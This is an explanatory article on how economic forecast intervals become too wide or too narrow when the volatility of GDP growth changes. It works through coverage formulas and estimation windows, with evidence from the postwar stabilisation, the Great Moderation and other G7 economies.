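# Forecast intervals when the volatility of economic growth changes: the postwar stabilisation and the Great Moderation

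## What a forecast interval promises and what volatility is

A forecast interval is a range that a forecaster says will contain an outcome with a stated probability. In the Reserve Bank of Australia's August 2026 *Statement on Monetary Policy*, the bank's economists forecast that real GDP, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the Australian economy produces, would grow by 1.8% over the year to the December quarter of 2028, with a 90% interval from −¾% to 4¼%. That range includes both a mild contraction and a boom, and the forecast still implies a 10% chance that growth will fall outside it.

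Economists set the width of a forecast interval from the size of past forecast errors. That works if the future is about as hard to predict as the past, but the history of growth gives reason to doubt this. In the United States, growth became steadier after the Second World War, and steadier again from about 1984. Intervals based on errors from before either change would have been too wide for the years after it, and intervals based on a calm period will be too narrow if growth becomes volatile again.

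In a long series of 90% intervals from the same procedure, about nine in ten should contain the outcome. A single outcome can't show whether the 90% was right, because Australian growth in 2028 could fall inside or outside the range even if the interval is a good one.

### Growth, errors and their spread

A growth rate is the percentage change in real GDP between two dates. The Australian forecast compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Statisticians annualise other figures, including many American ones, by compounding one quarter's change as if growth had continued at that rate for a year, so 0.5% becomes about 2%. The choice affects measured volatility. Suppose quarterly growth rates are independent and have a standard deviation of s. Growth over four quarters is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, so its standard deviation is about √4 × s, or 2s, while annualised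 quarterly growth has a standard deviation of about 4s, twice as large.

The variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which brings it back into percentage points. Growth of 1, 3, 1 and 3% in four successive years has a mean of 2%, a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. In November 2024 the Reserve Bank of Australia forecast growth of 2.3% over the year to June 2025. The outcome was 1.8%, so the error was −0.5 percentage points. That was fairly good by the bank's own standards, since its *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2025) gives the median size of its one-year-ahead errors since 1990 as 0.8 points.

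Volatility usually means the standard deviation of the growth rate, but a forecast interval should be based on the standard deviation of the forecast error, and the two can change by different amounts. If the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, the variance of growth is the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the errors. For example, if the forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the errors one of 1.6, growth has a standard deviation of 2.0 (1.44 + 2.56 = 4.00). If the predictable swings then disappeared and the surprises stayed the same size, the volatility of growth would fall by a fifth, to 1.6 points, but the interval should stay as wide as before. A fall in the volatility of growth is therefore a reason to suspect that intervals have become too wide, but confirming it requires checking whether the forecast errors have shrunk.

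### From a standard deviation to an interval

If forecast errors average zero and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, a 90% interval is

point forecast ± 1.645 × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the error. The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve: 5% of it lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and 5% lies as far below. Other probabilities need other multipliers. The Australian interval reaches about 2.5 points either side of the forecast, which under a normal distribution implies a σ of roughly 1.5. The table uses that value to work out what other intervals around the same 1.8% would look like.

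| Stated probability | Multiplier | Interval around 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.674 | 0.8% to 2.8% |
| 70% | 1.036 | 0.2% to 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.645 | −0.7% to 4.3% |
| 95% | 1.960 | −1.2% to 4.8% |
| 99% | 2.576 | −2.1% to 5.7% |

Forecasters have to estimate σ. The Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, uses the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared past error. Its July report calculates this from summer forecasts for the years 2006 to 2025 by various private and government forecasters. The result is ±1.7 percentage points for growth in the current year, ±1.8 for the next and ±2.2 for the one after. Its policymakers' median projection for growth in 2026 was 2.2%, so the range is 0.5% to 3.9%. One standard deviation either side of the mean covers 68% of a normal distribution, which the Federal Reserve rounds to "about 70 percent". A 90% interval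 on the same assumptions would be −0.6% to 5.0%.

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, but growth errors can depart from it in at least two ways. The risks may be greater on one side of the forecast, in which case a symmetric range is too narrow on that side. A few extreme years can also dominate the root mean squared error. Suppose that out of twenty errors, nineteen are 1 point in size and one is 6 points. The root mean squared error is then about 1.7, and a range of ±1.7 contains 95% of the outcomes, rather than the 68% expected under a normal distribution.

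Disagreement among forecasters is a poor measure of how uncertain a forecast is. The eighteen policymakers who submitted projections to the Federal Reserve in June 2026 put growth that year between 1.8% and 2.6%, a spread of 0.8 points, while the range based on past forecast errors is 3.4 points wide. Forecasters who read the same data and use similar models tend to produce forecasts that are much closer to one another than to the outcome.

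### Coverage on average and coverage now

An interval's nominal level is the probability stated for it, here 90%. Its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. An interval is calibrated when the two agree. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found that the Bank of England's fan charts, which shade nested intervals around a central forecast, were relatively well calibrated for inflation and less so for GDP growth. Some gap between coverage and nominal level will appear by chance in any short record, so the comparison needs a statistical test.

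Calibration is also a rather weak requirement. A forecaster could reach 90% coverage by giving a range of −50% to 50% in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth a tiny range far from any plausible growth rate. Useful intervals also have to be reasonably narrow, a property forecasters call sharpness.

A calibrated record can also mislead in a subtler way, especially when volatility changes. Suppose an economy spends half its years in a calm state, where forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, and half in a turbulent state, where the standard deviation is 2 points. A forecaster who wants 90% coverage but ignores the difference uses ±2.6 points every year. With normal errors, that range contains 99% of outcomes in the calm years and 81% in the turbulent ones. Average coverage is 90%, as intended, but the interval did not have a 90% chance of containing the outcome in any year.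 It should have been ±1.6 points in calm years and ±3.3 in turbulent ones.

Average coverage is the share of outcomes, over all dates, that fall inside their intervals. Coverage at a given time is the probability that the interval issued then will contain its outcome, given the conditions at that time. Intervals with 90% coverage at every date also have 90% coverage on average, but the example shows that intervals can have 90% coverage on average without having it at every date. This might matter little to a user if calm and turbulent years alternated quickly. But when each state lasts for decades, someone who starts work at the beginning of a turbulent era could spend a whole career using intervals that miss at about twice the stated rate.

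The Federal Reserve acknowledges in the notes to its projections that current conditions may differ from those that prevailed on average over the previous twenty years. It therefore asks each policymaker whether uncertainty is now lower than, higher than or broadly similar to that average. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes this practice as somewhat unusual among central banks. In every projection round from October 2007 to March 2013, a large majority of policymakers rated the outlook for growth as more uncertain than the historical average. From mid-2013 until the paper appeared, a large majority rated it as about average. Readers can infer from these answers which way to adjust the interval, but not by how much.

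### A change in the mean and a change in the variance

The mean and the variance of growth can change separately. If the earlier sequence 1, 3, 1, 3 becomes 0, 2, 0, 2, the mean falls by one point and the variance stays the same. If it becomes 0, 4, 0, 4, the mean stays the same and the variance rises from 1 to 4.

A forecaster who misses a change in the mean puts the interval in the wrong place. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, an unnoticed 1-point fall in the mean cuts the coverage of a 90% interval to about 74%, and nearly all the misses are below the lower end. After an unnoticed rise in the variance, the interval is still in the right place but too narrow, so more outcomes fall outside it at both ends. Since both mistakes lower coverage, the side on which the misses fall is a better clue to which one occurred.

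The root mean squared error combines bias and spread, since its square equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around that average. If forecasts run 1 point too high on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point around that bias, the root mean squared error is 1.4 points. A forecaster who puts 1.4 into the formula will widen the interval, when it would be better to lower it by 1 point.

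The two historical episodes that matter most here are changes in the variance of growth. The postwar stabilisation is the fall in the volatility of growth after the Second World War, compared with the decades before it. Economists have argued over its size, partly because scholars reconstructed much of the prewar record long afterwards from incomplete sources.

The Great Moderation is the further fall in the volatility of economic growth that began in the United States around 1984. In *The Great Moderation* (2013), Hakkio dated it from 1984 to mid-2007, but noted that economists had not agreed on the exact dates. He added that many other advanced economies became steadier at around the same time. He did not yet know whether the financial crisis had ended the Great Moderation or only interrupted it.

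### Who relies on these intervals

Central banks are the most visible users of forecast intervals. When they set interest rates, they weigh the most likely path of the economy against the alternatives, considering how likely each is and how much harm it would do. According to Reifschneider and Tulip, the banks that gauged uncertainty from past forecast errors as of 2017 included the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Australia, Canada, England and Sweden. Past errors are useful for this because they show how accurate forecasters were in practice, with the data they had at the time.

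A range simulated from a model also depends on history. Norges Bank, the central bank of Norway, simulated a model of the economy many times with shocks like those seen in the past. If shocks have since grown or shrunk, the simulated range will be too narrow or too wide, as would a range based on past errors. A forecaster can instead set the range by judgement, which can allow for a change that the data do not yet show. But psychologists have found that people regularly understate their uncertainty, often by large margins. Experts do so too, as do subjects who have been thoroughly warned about it.

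The width of the interval affects how seriously a central bank should take the risk of a recession. The Australian forecast was 1.8% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which under a normal distribution implies a chance of about 12% that output shrinks over the year. That chance would be 28% if the true standard deviation were twice as large, and about 1% if it were half as large. A bank whose intervals are too narrow will prepare too little for a slump, and may mistake an ordinary forecast error for a sign that the economy has changed. If the intervals are too wide, the bank will guard against very unlikely slumps, which will somewhat hinder its other aims, and it may overlook an error that does signal a change.

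Budget offices need growth forecasts because tax revenue rises and falls with GDP. American Action Forum's *How CBO's Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts* compares two official forecasts of long-run American growth, about 1.8% a year from the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, and 2.9% from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. After ten years, the economy would be 11% larger at the higher rate, and revenue would be larger by about as much if taxes kept their share of GDP. The two point forecasts alone don't show whether such a gap is within the usual range of error. An interval that is too narrow encourages a legislature to commit money it may never receive and to keep too small a reserve. If the interval is too wide, the legislature ties up money in reserves, and almost any projection counts as plausible, which makes optimistic ones easier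 to defend.

Long-run planners, such as those who design pension systems or power grids, care about the level of GDP decades ahead. If they underestimate the uncertainty, they build for one path and have no fallback; if they overestimate it, they pay for capacity and guarantees that nobody will use. Their intervals depend on volatility less than a one-year forecaster's do. Let σ be the standard deviation of yearly surprises, independent from year to year, and let τ be the standard deviation of the planner's uncertainty about mean growth. The variance of total growth over h years is then approximately

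hσ² + h²τ²

because independent surprises partly cancel, while a mistake about the mean repeats every year. With σ at 2 points and τ at 0.5, the 90% interval is about ±3.4 points after one year and ±26 after twenty-five. Halving σ shrinks the first to ±1.8 and the second only to ±22. A planner who misjudges volatility still gets the width wrong, but over such a horizon uncertainty about mean growth accounts for most of it.

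## How a change in variance makes intervals too wide or too narrow

Suppose forecast errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation r, but the forecaster believes the standard deviation is s. The 90% interval will extend 1.645 × s either side of the point forecast, when it should extend 1.645 × r. How often it contains the outcome depends only on the ratio of s to r.

### The coverage formula

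The outcome falls inside the interval when the error e is smaller in size than 1.645 × s. Dividing both sides by r turns this condition into |e/r| < 1.645 × s/r. A normal error divided by its own standard deviation follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a step that Hitchcock, in *STAT 520*, a set of lecture slides on time series, uses to construct forecast intervals. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, then

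coverage = 2Φ(1.645 × s/r) − 1

When s equals r, coverage is the nominal 90%, because Φ(1.645) is 0.95. If volatility halves and the forecaster keeps the old value, s/r is 2 and coverage rises to 99.9%. If volatility doubles instead, s/r is ½ and coverage falls to 59%. For other nominal levels, only the multiplier 1.645 changes.

| True volatility ÷ assumed volatility | Coverage of a 50% interval | Coverage of a 90% interval | Coverage of a 99% interval |
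|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 63% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 93% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 1.1 | 46% | 87% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 73% | 91% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 80% |

Small errors in estimating volatility are unavoidable, but a 10% error moves the coverage of a 90% interval by only 3 or 4 percentage points. Larger errors matter most for intervals with high nominal coverage. If volatility doubles and the interval is left unchanged, misses become about four times as common for a 90% interval and twenty times as common for a 99% interval. People who use the interval to rule out a deep slump are therefore the most exposed, because they need high coverage.

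More data will not correct a forecast interval's coverage if the forecaster keeps assuming the wrong variance. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (Nachman and Thaler, 2026) works through a closely related case, in which a hypothetical analyst calculates an interval for the unknown mean of normal data and assumes a standard deviation of 1. With any number of observations, the interval covers the true mean too rarely if the true standard deviation is greater than 1 and too often if it is smaller.

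Electricity prices show how far coverage can fall in practice. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studied intervals based on past forecast errors around the date when Australia began settling its electricity market every five minutes. A 90% interval fixed before the change contained the outcome on only 51.5% of the next 400 days. Under the formula, that would mean volatility had risen to about 2.4 times its old level. This is probably an upper estimate, since a shift in the average error would also have lowered coverage.

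### How fast a rolling window adapts

Most forecasters re-estimate s as new forecast errors arrive, so the error in the intervals' width depends on how quickly s approaches the new true value.

A rolling window uses the most recent W errors. Suppose the variance changed k periods ago, with k smaller than W. The window then holds W − k errors from before the break, whose squares average σ²_old, and k errors from after it, whose squares average σ²_new. The estimated variance is, on average,

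s² = [(W − k) × σ²_old + k × σ²_new] / W

Each new period replaces one old squared error with a new one, so the estimate moves linearly from the old variance to the new one, reaching it after W periods.

Suppose the window is 80 quarters long and volatility doubles from 1 point to 2. Twenty quarters after the break, the window contains 60 errors with a variance of 1 and 20 with a variance of 4. The estimated variance is (60 + 80)/80 = 1.75, so s is about 1.32. Since r is now 2, the ratio is 0.66 and coverage is about 72%, which means that outcomes still fall outside the interval nearly three times as often as they should.

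Suppose volatility halves, from 2 points to 1. After forty quarters, half the window comes from the calmer period and the variance estimate is 2.5, so s is 1.58. Even with ten years of calm data, the intervals are 58% too wide and their coverage is still about 99%.

The estimate s responds faster to a rise in volatility than to a fall because it averages squared errors. If volatility is twice as high in one period as in another, a typical error from the volatile period counts four times as much as one from the calm period, so a few large errors raise s quickly when volatility increases. When volatility falls back, the large errors still in the window keep s too high until they drop out. Even when only a quarter of the window comes from the volatile period, the interval is about a third too wide.

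Twenty years is a realistic choice because the Federal Reserve bases its published ranges on twenty years of errors, although those ranges extend only one root mean squared error either side of the projection. If volatility doubled, their coverage would drop from 68% to 38% and would recover only to about 49% after five years.

Delay and sampling noise make real windows somewhat worse than the formula suggests. The error of a two-year-ahead forecast becomes known only two years after the forecaster issues it, so the window always lags behind the intervals based on it. Sampling noise gives an estimate from 80 normally distributed errors a standard error of about 8%. A shorter window would adapt faster but be noisier, and Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that keeping some data from before a break can be optimal.

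### Why an expanding window adapts ever more slowly

An expanding window never drops an observation. If it held n errors at the time of the break, then k periods later the new variance has a weight of k/(n + k), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The table compares the two schemes for a nominal 90% interval, with 80 quarters of data in each window at the time of the break.

| Quarters since the break | Volatility doubled: rolling | Volatility doubled: expanding | Volatility halved: rolling | Volatility halved: expanding |
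|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 59% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 72% | 70% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 40 | 81% | 76% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| 60 | 86% | 79% | 97% | 99.3% |
| 80 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 99.1% |
| 240 | 90% | 86% | 90% | 97% |

For the first few years after the break, the rolling and expanding windows give similar coverage. They then diverge because each new quarter has a smaller effect on the expanding window than the last. In the rolling window, each new quarter shifts 1/80 of the weight to the new variance. In the expanding window, it shifts about 1/80 just after the break, 1/320 twenty years later and 1/1,280 after sixty years. The expanding window therefore takes sixty years to reach the coverage that the rolling window reaches in fifteen. If it had held 160 quarters at the time of the break, it would take 120 years.

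American data show the same pattern. Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, simulated the forecasts that several statistical models would have made from 1985 to 2008, using GDP data as they stood at the time. The forecasts covered GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve targets. One version assumed a constant variance and used an expanding window starting in 1961, which included the volatile 1970s. Its nominal 70% intervals for one quarter ahead contained 84% to 95% of outcomes, depending on the variable. With an 80-quarter rolling window, they contained 74% to 91%.

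Using the coverage formula in reverse gives a rough estimate of the excess width. If the errors were normal, the expanding-window intervals were between 36% and 87% too wide, and the rolling-window intervals were between 8% and 61% too wide. The rolling window had only partly corrected the excess width over these years.

Clark judged that a constant-variance model estimated on data from 1960 to 2006 would probably have given intervals for 2007 growth that were far too wide. By late 2008, a forecaster who had responded by using only data from 1985 onwards would probably have made the intervals for 2009 too narrow.

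### How an average hides the fault

The turbulent and calm years described earlier, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 points, could also be two long eras, with the volatile one first. Pooling them gives an average variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.58. This is why a single range of ±2.6 points has 90% coverage overall but not in either era alone.

That near-perfect average is partly luck, as the results at other nominal levels show.

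| Nominal level | Coverage, volatile era | Coverage, calm era | Coverage, both eras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 71% | 56% |
| 70% | 59% | 90% | 74% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 88% | 99.8% | 94% |
| 99% | 96% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Over the whole record, the 50% interval contains too many outcomes, while outcomes fall outside the 99% interval about twice as often as they should. Coverage is about right near the 90% level, which forecasters often use. Checking several levels would reveal the problem, though the gaps in the last column are much smaller than the gaps between the eras.

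The example also relies on hindsight, since nobody in the volatile era could have known the pooled standard deviation. A forecaster who began with the correct value of 2 and then used an expanding window would have had 90% coverage in the volatile era and more than 99% in the calm one, or about 95% overall. The average would reveal the problem but understate the excess coverage in the calm era by about half. The pooled figure matters most when an economist fits a constant variance to a long historical sample and checks the intervals against that same sample.

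Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most of the literature assumed a constant error variance even where the data clearly contradicted it, and tested only whether intervals had the right coverage on average. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, warned that such a test would pass intervals whose coverage was right on average but wrong at any given time.

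An interval that is too wide can still have nearly the right coverage if the forecasts are biased. In one of Clark's rolling-window models, the 70% interval for the federal funds rate one quarter ahead had a coverage of 93%, so it was much too wide. Two years ahead, coverage was 70.5%, but 27.3% of outcomes fell below the interval and only 2.2% above it. The model's forecasts were about 1.2 percentage points too high on average, which shifted a wide interval so far upwards that it missed about as many outcomes as a correct 70% interval would.

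### Why pooled eras have fat tails

A distribution has fat tails if extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution with the same variance. Pooling two eras with normal errors but different variances produces fat tails, even though neither era has them. In the example above, 4.7 points is three pooled standard deviations, and a normal distribution would produce larger errors 0.27% of the time. In the volatile era, 4.7 points is only about 2.4 standard deviations, so larger errors occur 1.8% of the time. They almost never occur in the calm era, so the pooled frequency is about 0.9%, more than three times the normal figure. The calm era also contributes an unusually large number of errors close to zero.

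A common measure of this shape is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the errors divided by the square of their variance. It equals 3 for any normal distribution. For normal errors whose variance differs between periods,

kurtosis = 3 × (1 + V/M²)

where M is the average of the variances and V is the variance of those variances across periods. Here M is 2.5 and V is 2.25, so kurtosis is about 4.1. Any change in variance makes V positive and pushes kurtosis above 3.

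A forecaster who sees fat tails may mistakenly attribute them to the shape of the distribution and replace the normal curve with a fatter-tailed one of constant width. That would improve average coverage at every level in the table, but the intervals would still be too narrow in the volatile era and too wide in the calm one.

There is some evidence that the change in variance caused the fat tails in American growth rates. Fagiolo and colleagues found that the fat tails remained after adjustments for outliers and changing variance. *The Great Moderation Flattens Fat Tails* (Fang, Miller and Lee, 2008) models quarterly output growth with GARCH, in which each quarter's variance depends on the size of recent surprises and on its own recent level. The fat tails disappeared once the model included a lasting break in the variance. The data do not include the pandemic quarters, and the result does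 not guarantee normal errors within every future regime.

### Too wide and too narrow are different problems

Intervals that are too narrow are easier to detect early than intervals that are too wide. Over ten years of quarterly forecasts, a sound 90% interval should miss about 4 outcomes out of 40. If volatility has doubled and the forecaster hasn't adjusted, it will miss about 16. If volatility has halved, it will probably miss none, but the count can only fall from 4 to 0, and a short run without misses is also quite likely for a sound interval. Formal tests can establish how many outcomes are needed to distinguish the two. Someone also has to explain each miss, whereas an outcome well inside an overly wide interval looks like a success.

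Bank regulation shows how this can affect incentives. Under American rules that took effect in January 1998, large trading banks had to estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. Lopez describes how regulators counted the days out of 250 on which the actual loss was greater. An accurate model would average 2.5 such days. Up to four left the bank's capital multiplier at its minimum of 3, and ten or more raised it to 4, but there was no adjustment for too few. If volatility doubled unnoticed, the coverage formula implies about 31 excess losses in a year, well above the threshold of ten. If it halved, there would be practically none, but an accurate model would also show none in about one year in twelve. The bank would still be worse off, because the capital requirement rose with the estimated loss, so it would set aside roughly twice as much as it needed.

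An interval that is too wide therefore does steady harm, while one that is too narrow does occasional and sometimes large harm. The interval score, a standard measure for which lower is better, penalises both errors. For a 90% interval, it adds the width to 20 times the distance by which any outcome falls outside. With normal errors, an interval twice as wide as it should be has an expected score about 60% worse than the best possible, and one half as wide has a score about 52% worse. The two errors are almost equally bad by this measure, even though a count of misses makes the narrow interval look far worse. A user's losses may be more lopsided than the score implies, especially if a single unexpected slump could exhaust a reserve.

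## How far the volatility of growth fell after 1945 and after 1984

How badly an old forecast interval fits a new period depends on the ratio of the old volatility to the new. Gadea, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós (2018), in *The decline in volatility in the US economy*, measured volatility in quarterly American GDP from 1875 to mid-2014. Most earlier work on the Great Moderation had used only postwar data, so it couldn't compare the 1984 drop in volatility with the one after the war.

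Gadea and colleagues first checked whether average growth had changed, since an unnoticed shift in the mean can look like a change in variance. They found no evidence of a break, as the test statistic was 2.5, below the required 8.6. They then ran three tests on the variance, all of which placed one break in 1984 and another soon after the Second World War, in 1946, 1947 or 1951 depending on the test. Two of the tests also detected a break in the second half of 1917, which the researchers judged less robust and set aside when they divided the record into eras.

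| Growth from one quarter to the next | 1875–1946 | 1946–1984 | 1984–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.84% | 0.87% | 0.66% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 2.92 | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| Best quarter | 7.97% | 3.91% | 1.87% |
| Worst quarter | −8.76% | −2.62% | −2.14% |
| Kurtosis | 3.76 | 3.11 | 6.87 |

The standard deviation of growth fell by 60% after the war and by a further 49% after 1984. If a forecaster had predicted the era's average growth every quarter and assumed normal errors, the right 90% interval would have been ±4.8 points before 1946, ±1.9 points from 1946 to 1984, and ±1.0 point from 1984 to 2014. Each of the first two intervals would have covered more than 99.8% of outcomes if used in the next era. The 1984–2014 interval would have covered only about 60% of outcomes in 1946–1984.

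Tests did not identify either the Great Depression of the 1930s or the Great Recession of 2007–2009 as a break, meaning a lasting change in variance. The Depression was severe, but it fell within an era that was already very volatile. When Gadea and colleagues applied one of their tests to the years before 1951, the most likely break date was the end of 1929, but the evidence for a break then was weak.

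The calmest era also has the fattest tails. Its worst quarter was 4.7 standard deviations below the mean, and a quarter that bad has a probability of less than one in half a million under a normal distribution. The worst quarter before 1946 was only 3.3 standard deviations below the mean. Fang, Miller and Lee found that fat tails disappeared once they allowed for a break in variance, but their article appeared in 2008, too early to include the worst of that recession. A forecaster who estimates σ from calm years and calculates a 99% interval from the normal distribution will probably set the lower end too high.

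### What changed within the business cycle

Volatility can fall because recessions become rarer or milder, or because growth becomes steadier between them. Gadea and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities using the recession dates of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body whose dates most American economists accept. Before 1946 the average recession lasted 6.6 quarters and the average expansion 9.2, so the economy spent about 42% of its time in recession. That share fell to 22% between 1946 and 1984 and to 12% afterwards. The average drop in output from peak to trough was about 5.3% before 1946, 1.9% between 1946 and 1984, and 1.7% afterwards.

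They then took the growth rates of 1946–1984 and replaced each recession with one drawn at random from the years before 1946. They reran the break test on the altered series, and repeated this 10,000 times. If milder and shorter recessions explain the postwar fall in volatility, the break should disappear once both sides of it contain the same kind of recession. They did the same with expansions, and then repeated both replacements for the 1984 break.

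| Break | Change to the later era | Break still found after swapping recessions | Break still found after swapping expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the war | 1946–1984 receives phases from 1875–1946 | 48% | 31% |
| 1984 | 1984–2014 receives phases from 1946–1984 | 100% | 0% |

Gadea and colleagues concluded that both recessions and expansions changed after the war, but that the Great Moderation came entirely from changes in expansions. Before 1984, recoveries tended to begin with a burst of rapid growth. After 1984, that burst largely disappeared and expansions lasted twice as long.

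The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the economy had only three recessions between 1984 and 2014, about eleven quarters in all, and they were nearly as deep as those of the previous era. Replacing so few quarters with similar ones could hardly have removed the break. Still, the figure supports the conclusion that recessions did not become noticeably milder after 1984. A forecaster could reasonably have narrowed the interval for an ordinary quarter of expansion, but had no comparable reason to expect shallower recessions.

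Blanchard and Simon (2001), in *The Long and Large Decline in U.S. Output Volatility*, had reached a similar view with a different method. They estimated the standard deviation of growth shocks over successive 20-quarter windows and allowed average growth to be lower during recessions, which removes much of the effect of slumps on measured volatility. The standard deviation still fell, from about 1.2% a quarter at the start of the 1950s to about 0.4% at the end of the 1990s. Most of the decline was in routine quarter-to-quarter movements, so a run of years without large shocks would not have produced it.

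### A sharp break or a long decline

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, examined 168 quarterly economic series from 1959 to 2001, covering output, employment, prices, housing and finance. For each, they fitted an autoregression, a model that predicts a series from its own recent values, and tested whether the variance of the model's errors had changed. They rejected constant variance for two-thirds of the series, and about 40% had a significant break between 1983 and 1985.

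For GDP growth, their best estimate of the date was the second quarter of 1983. The 67% confidence interval ran from late 1982 to the third quarter of 1985. Even with 17 years of hindsight, the conventional 95% interval spanned almost eight years, from the start of 1982 to the end of 1989. They preferred to report the 67% interval because errors in estimated break dates have fat tails, which makes 95% intervals very wide.

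Economists were slow to notice the fall in volatility after 1984. The earliest analysis Stock and Watson knew of was an unpublished Federal Reserve memorandum from 1990, and the first published articles to identify the break appeared in 1999 and 2000. For about fifteen years, forecasters who relied on published research would have had no reason to narrow their forecast intervals.

Stock and Watson also checked whether forecast errors had shrunk along with the volatility of growth. They fitted a model of GDP growth, inflation, interest rates and commodity prices separately to 1960–1983 and 1984–2001. The model's coefficients describe how a disturbance spreads through the economy over time, and its errors measure the disturbances. The implied standard deviation of growth over four quarters was 2.76 percentage points in the early period and 1.43 in the later one. Combining the early coefficients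 with the late errors gave 1.48, while combining the late coefficients with the early errors gave 2.63. Nearly all of the fall came from smaller errors, so in this model a forecast interval for GDP growth should have narrowed by roughly as much as volatility fell. However, these are errors within the sample used to fit the model, and forecasters working in real time would have made larger ones.

Blanchard and Simon disagreed about the shape of the decline. They saw a steady fall in volatility over several decades, interrupted by the inflationary 1970s and early 1980s. In their 20-quarter windows, the standard deviation of growth fell from about 1.5% a quarter in the early 1950s to less than 0.5% in the late 1990s. In their view, the drop in 1984 was only a return to this trend.

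To decide between the two accounts, Stock and Watson fitted a regression that allowed for both. With |e| as the absolute size of the model's error in quarter t, they estimated

|e| = a + b × t + c × D + noise

where D is 0 before the break date and 1 from then on. If volatility declined gradually, b should differ from zero and c should not. For GDP they found the opposite. The break was significant at the 1% level, the trend was not significant at all, and the estimated date was the same as before. Some parts of the economy, such as the production of nondurable goods, fitted a trend better.

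The evidence favours a break in 1984 but doesn't fully rule out the longer decline. Stock and Watson's data start in 1959, so their test leaves out the early 1950s, when Blanchard and Simon's trend begins. The rolling-window estimates are imprecise, because a standard deviation estimated from 20 normal observations has a standard error of about 16%. A window of that length also spreads a sudden change over five years, so a chart of the estimates would look fairly gradual even if the true change happened all at once.

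How a forecaster should use old data depends on whether volatility fell in a single break or is drifting downwards. If there was a single break in 1984, all the years since then are equally informative about current volatility, and pooling them gives a precise estimate. If volatility is drifting downwards, even data from ten years ago will make the intervals somewhat too wide, so the forecaster should give recent errors more weight.

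### Other large economies

Volatility also fell in most of the other G7 countries, though not at the same time. In *Understanding Changes in International Business Cycle Dynamics*, Stock and Watson (2005) compared four-quarter growth in GDP per head and tested each country for a single break in the variance of forecast errors.

| Country | Standard deviation, 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990–2002 | Estimated break in error variance |
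|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.83 | 1.82 | 2.67 | 2.24 | 1991 |
| France | 1.24 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 1968 |
| Germany | 2.56 | 2.13 | 1.67 | 1.53 | 1993 |
| Italy | 2.34 | 3.14 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1980 |
| Japan | 2.19 | 3.16 | 1.57 | 2.08 | none found |
| United Kingdom | 1.84 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 1.60 | 1980 |
| United States | 2.09 | 2.74 | 2.66 | 1.47 | 1983 |

A single break in volatility described the United States well, but not most of the other countries. German volatility fell gradually, and Japanese volatility fell and then rose again in the 1990s. A forecaster outside the United States who discards all data from before 1984 is therefore using a US break date that may not apply.

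In Canada, growth over four quarters was more volatile after 1980 than before, but the standard error of a one-quarter-ahead forecast, measured at an annual rate, fell from 3.8 percentage points in 1960–1983 to 2.3 in 1984–2002. Shocks had become smaller but more persistent, so a bad quarter was more likely than before to be followed by another.

With greater persistence, the right adjustment also depends on how far ahead the forecaster looks. As a rough calculation, suppose that growth in each quarter depends only on growth in the quarter before, with the persistence that Stock and Watson estimated for Canada: zero in the early period and 0.56 in the later one. Canada's one-quarter interval should then have narrowed by about 40%. The standard error for growth over the coming year would have been 1.9 points in both periods, because the smaller shocks now added up instead of partly cancelling.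 For the United States, the same calculation gives an interval that is 51% narrower one quarter ahead and about 42% narrower over a year.

Monthly data suggest that volatility changed at more similar times across countries. Van Dijk, Osborn and Sensier (2002), in *Changes in Variability of the Business Cycle in the G7 Countries*, tested 125 series from 1960 to 2000 and found a significant change in volatility in 102 of them. For industrial production, every significant break fell between 1984 and 1990. Reductions in volatility were widespread in output and consumer prices, but 32 of the 102 series became more volatile, and increases outnumbered reductions among long-term interest rates, share prices and exchange rates.

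### Whether the prewar figures are comparable

Official American national accounts go back to 1929, and the official quarterly GDP series that Blanchard and Simon used starts in 1947. Most surviving records for earlier years cover commodities (the products of farms, mines and factories), and data on trade and services are largely missing.

Simon Kuznets, the economist who built the main historical series, filled the gap before 1919 by multiplying commodity output by fixed ratios to account for transport and the margins of wholesalers and shopkeepers. This method is reasonable for long-run growth but can exaggerate the business cycle. If commodities make up half of output and fall by 10% in a slump while everything else falls by 2%, total output falls by 6%, but a series that scales up commodity output falls by 10%.

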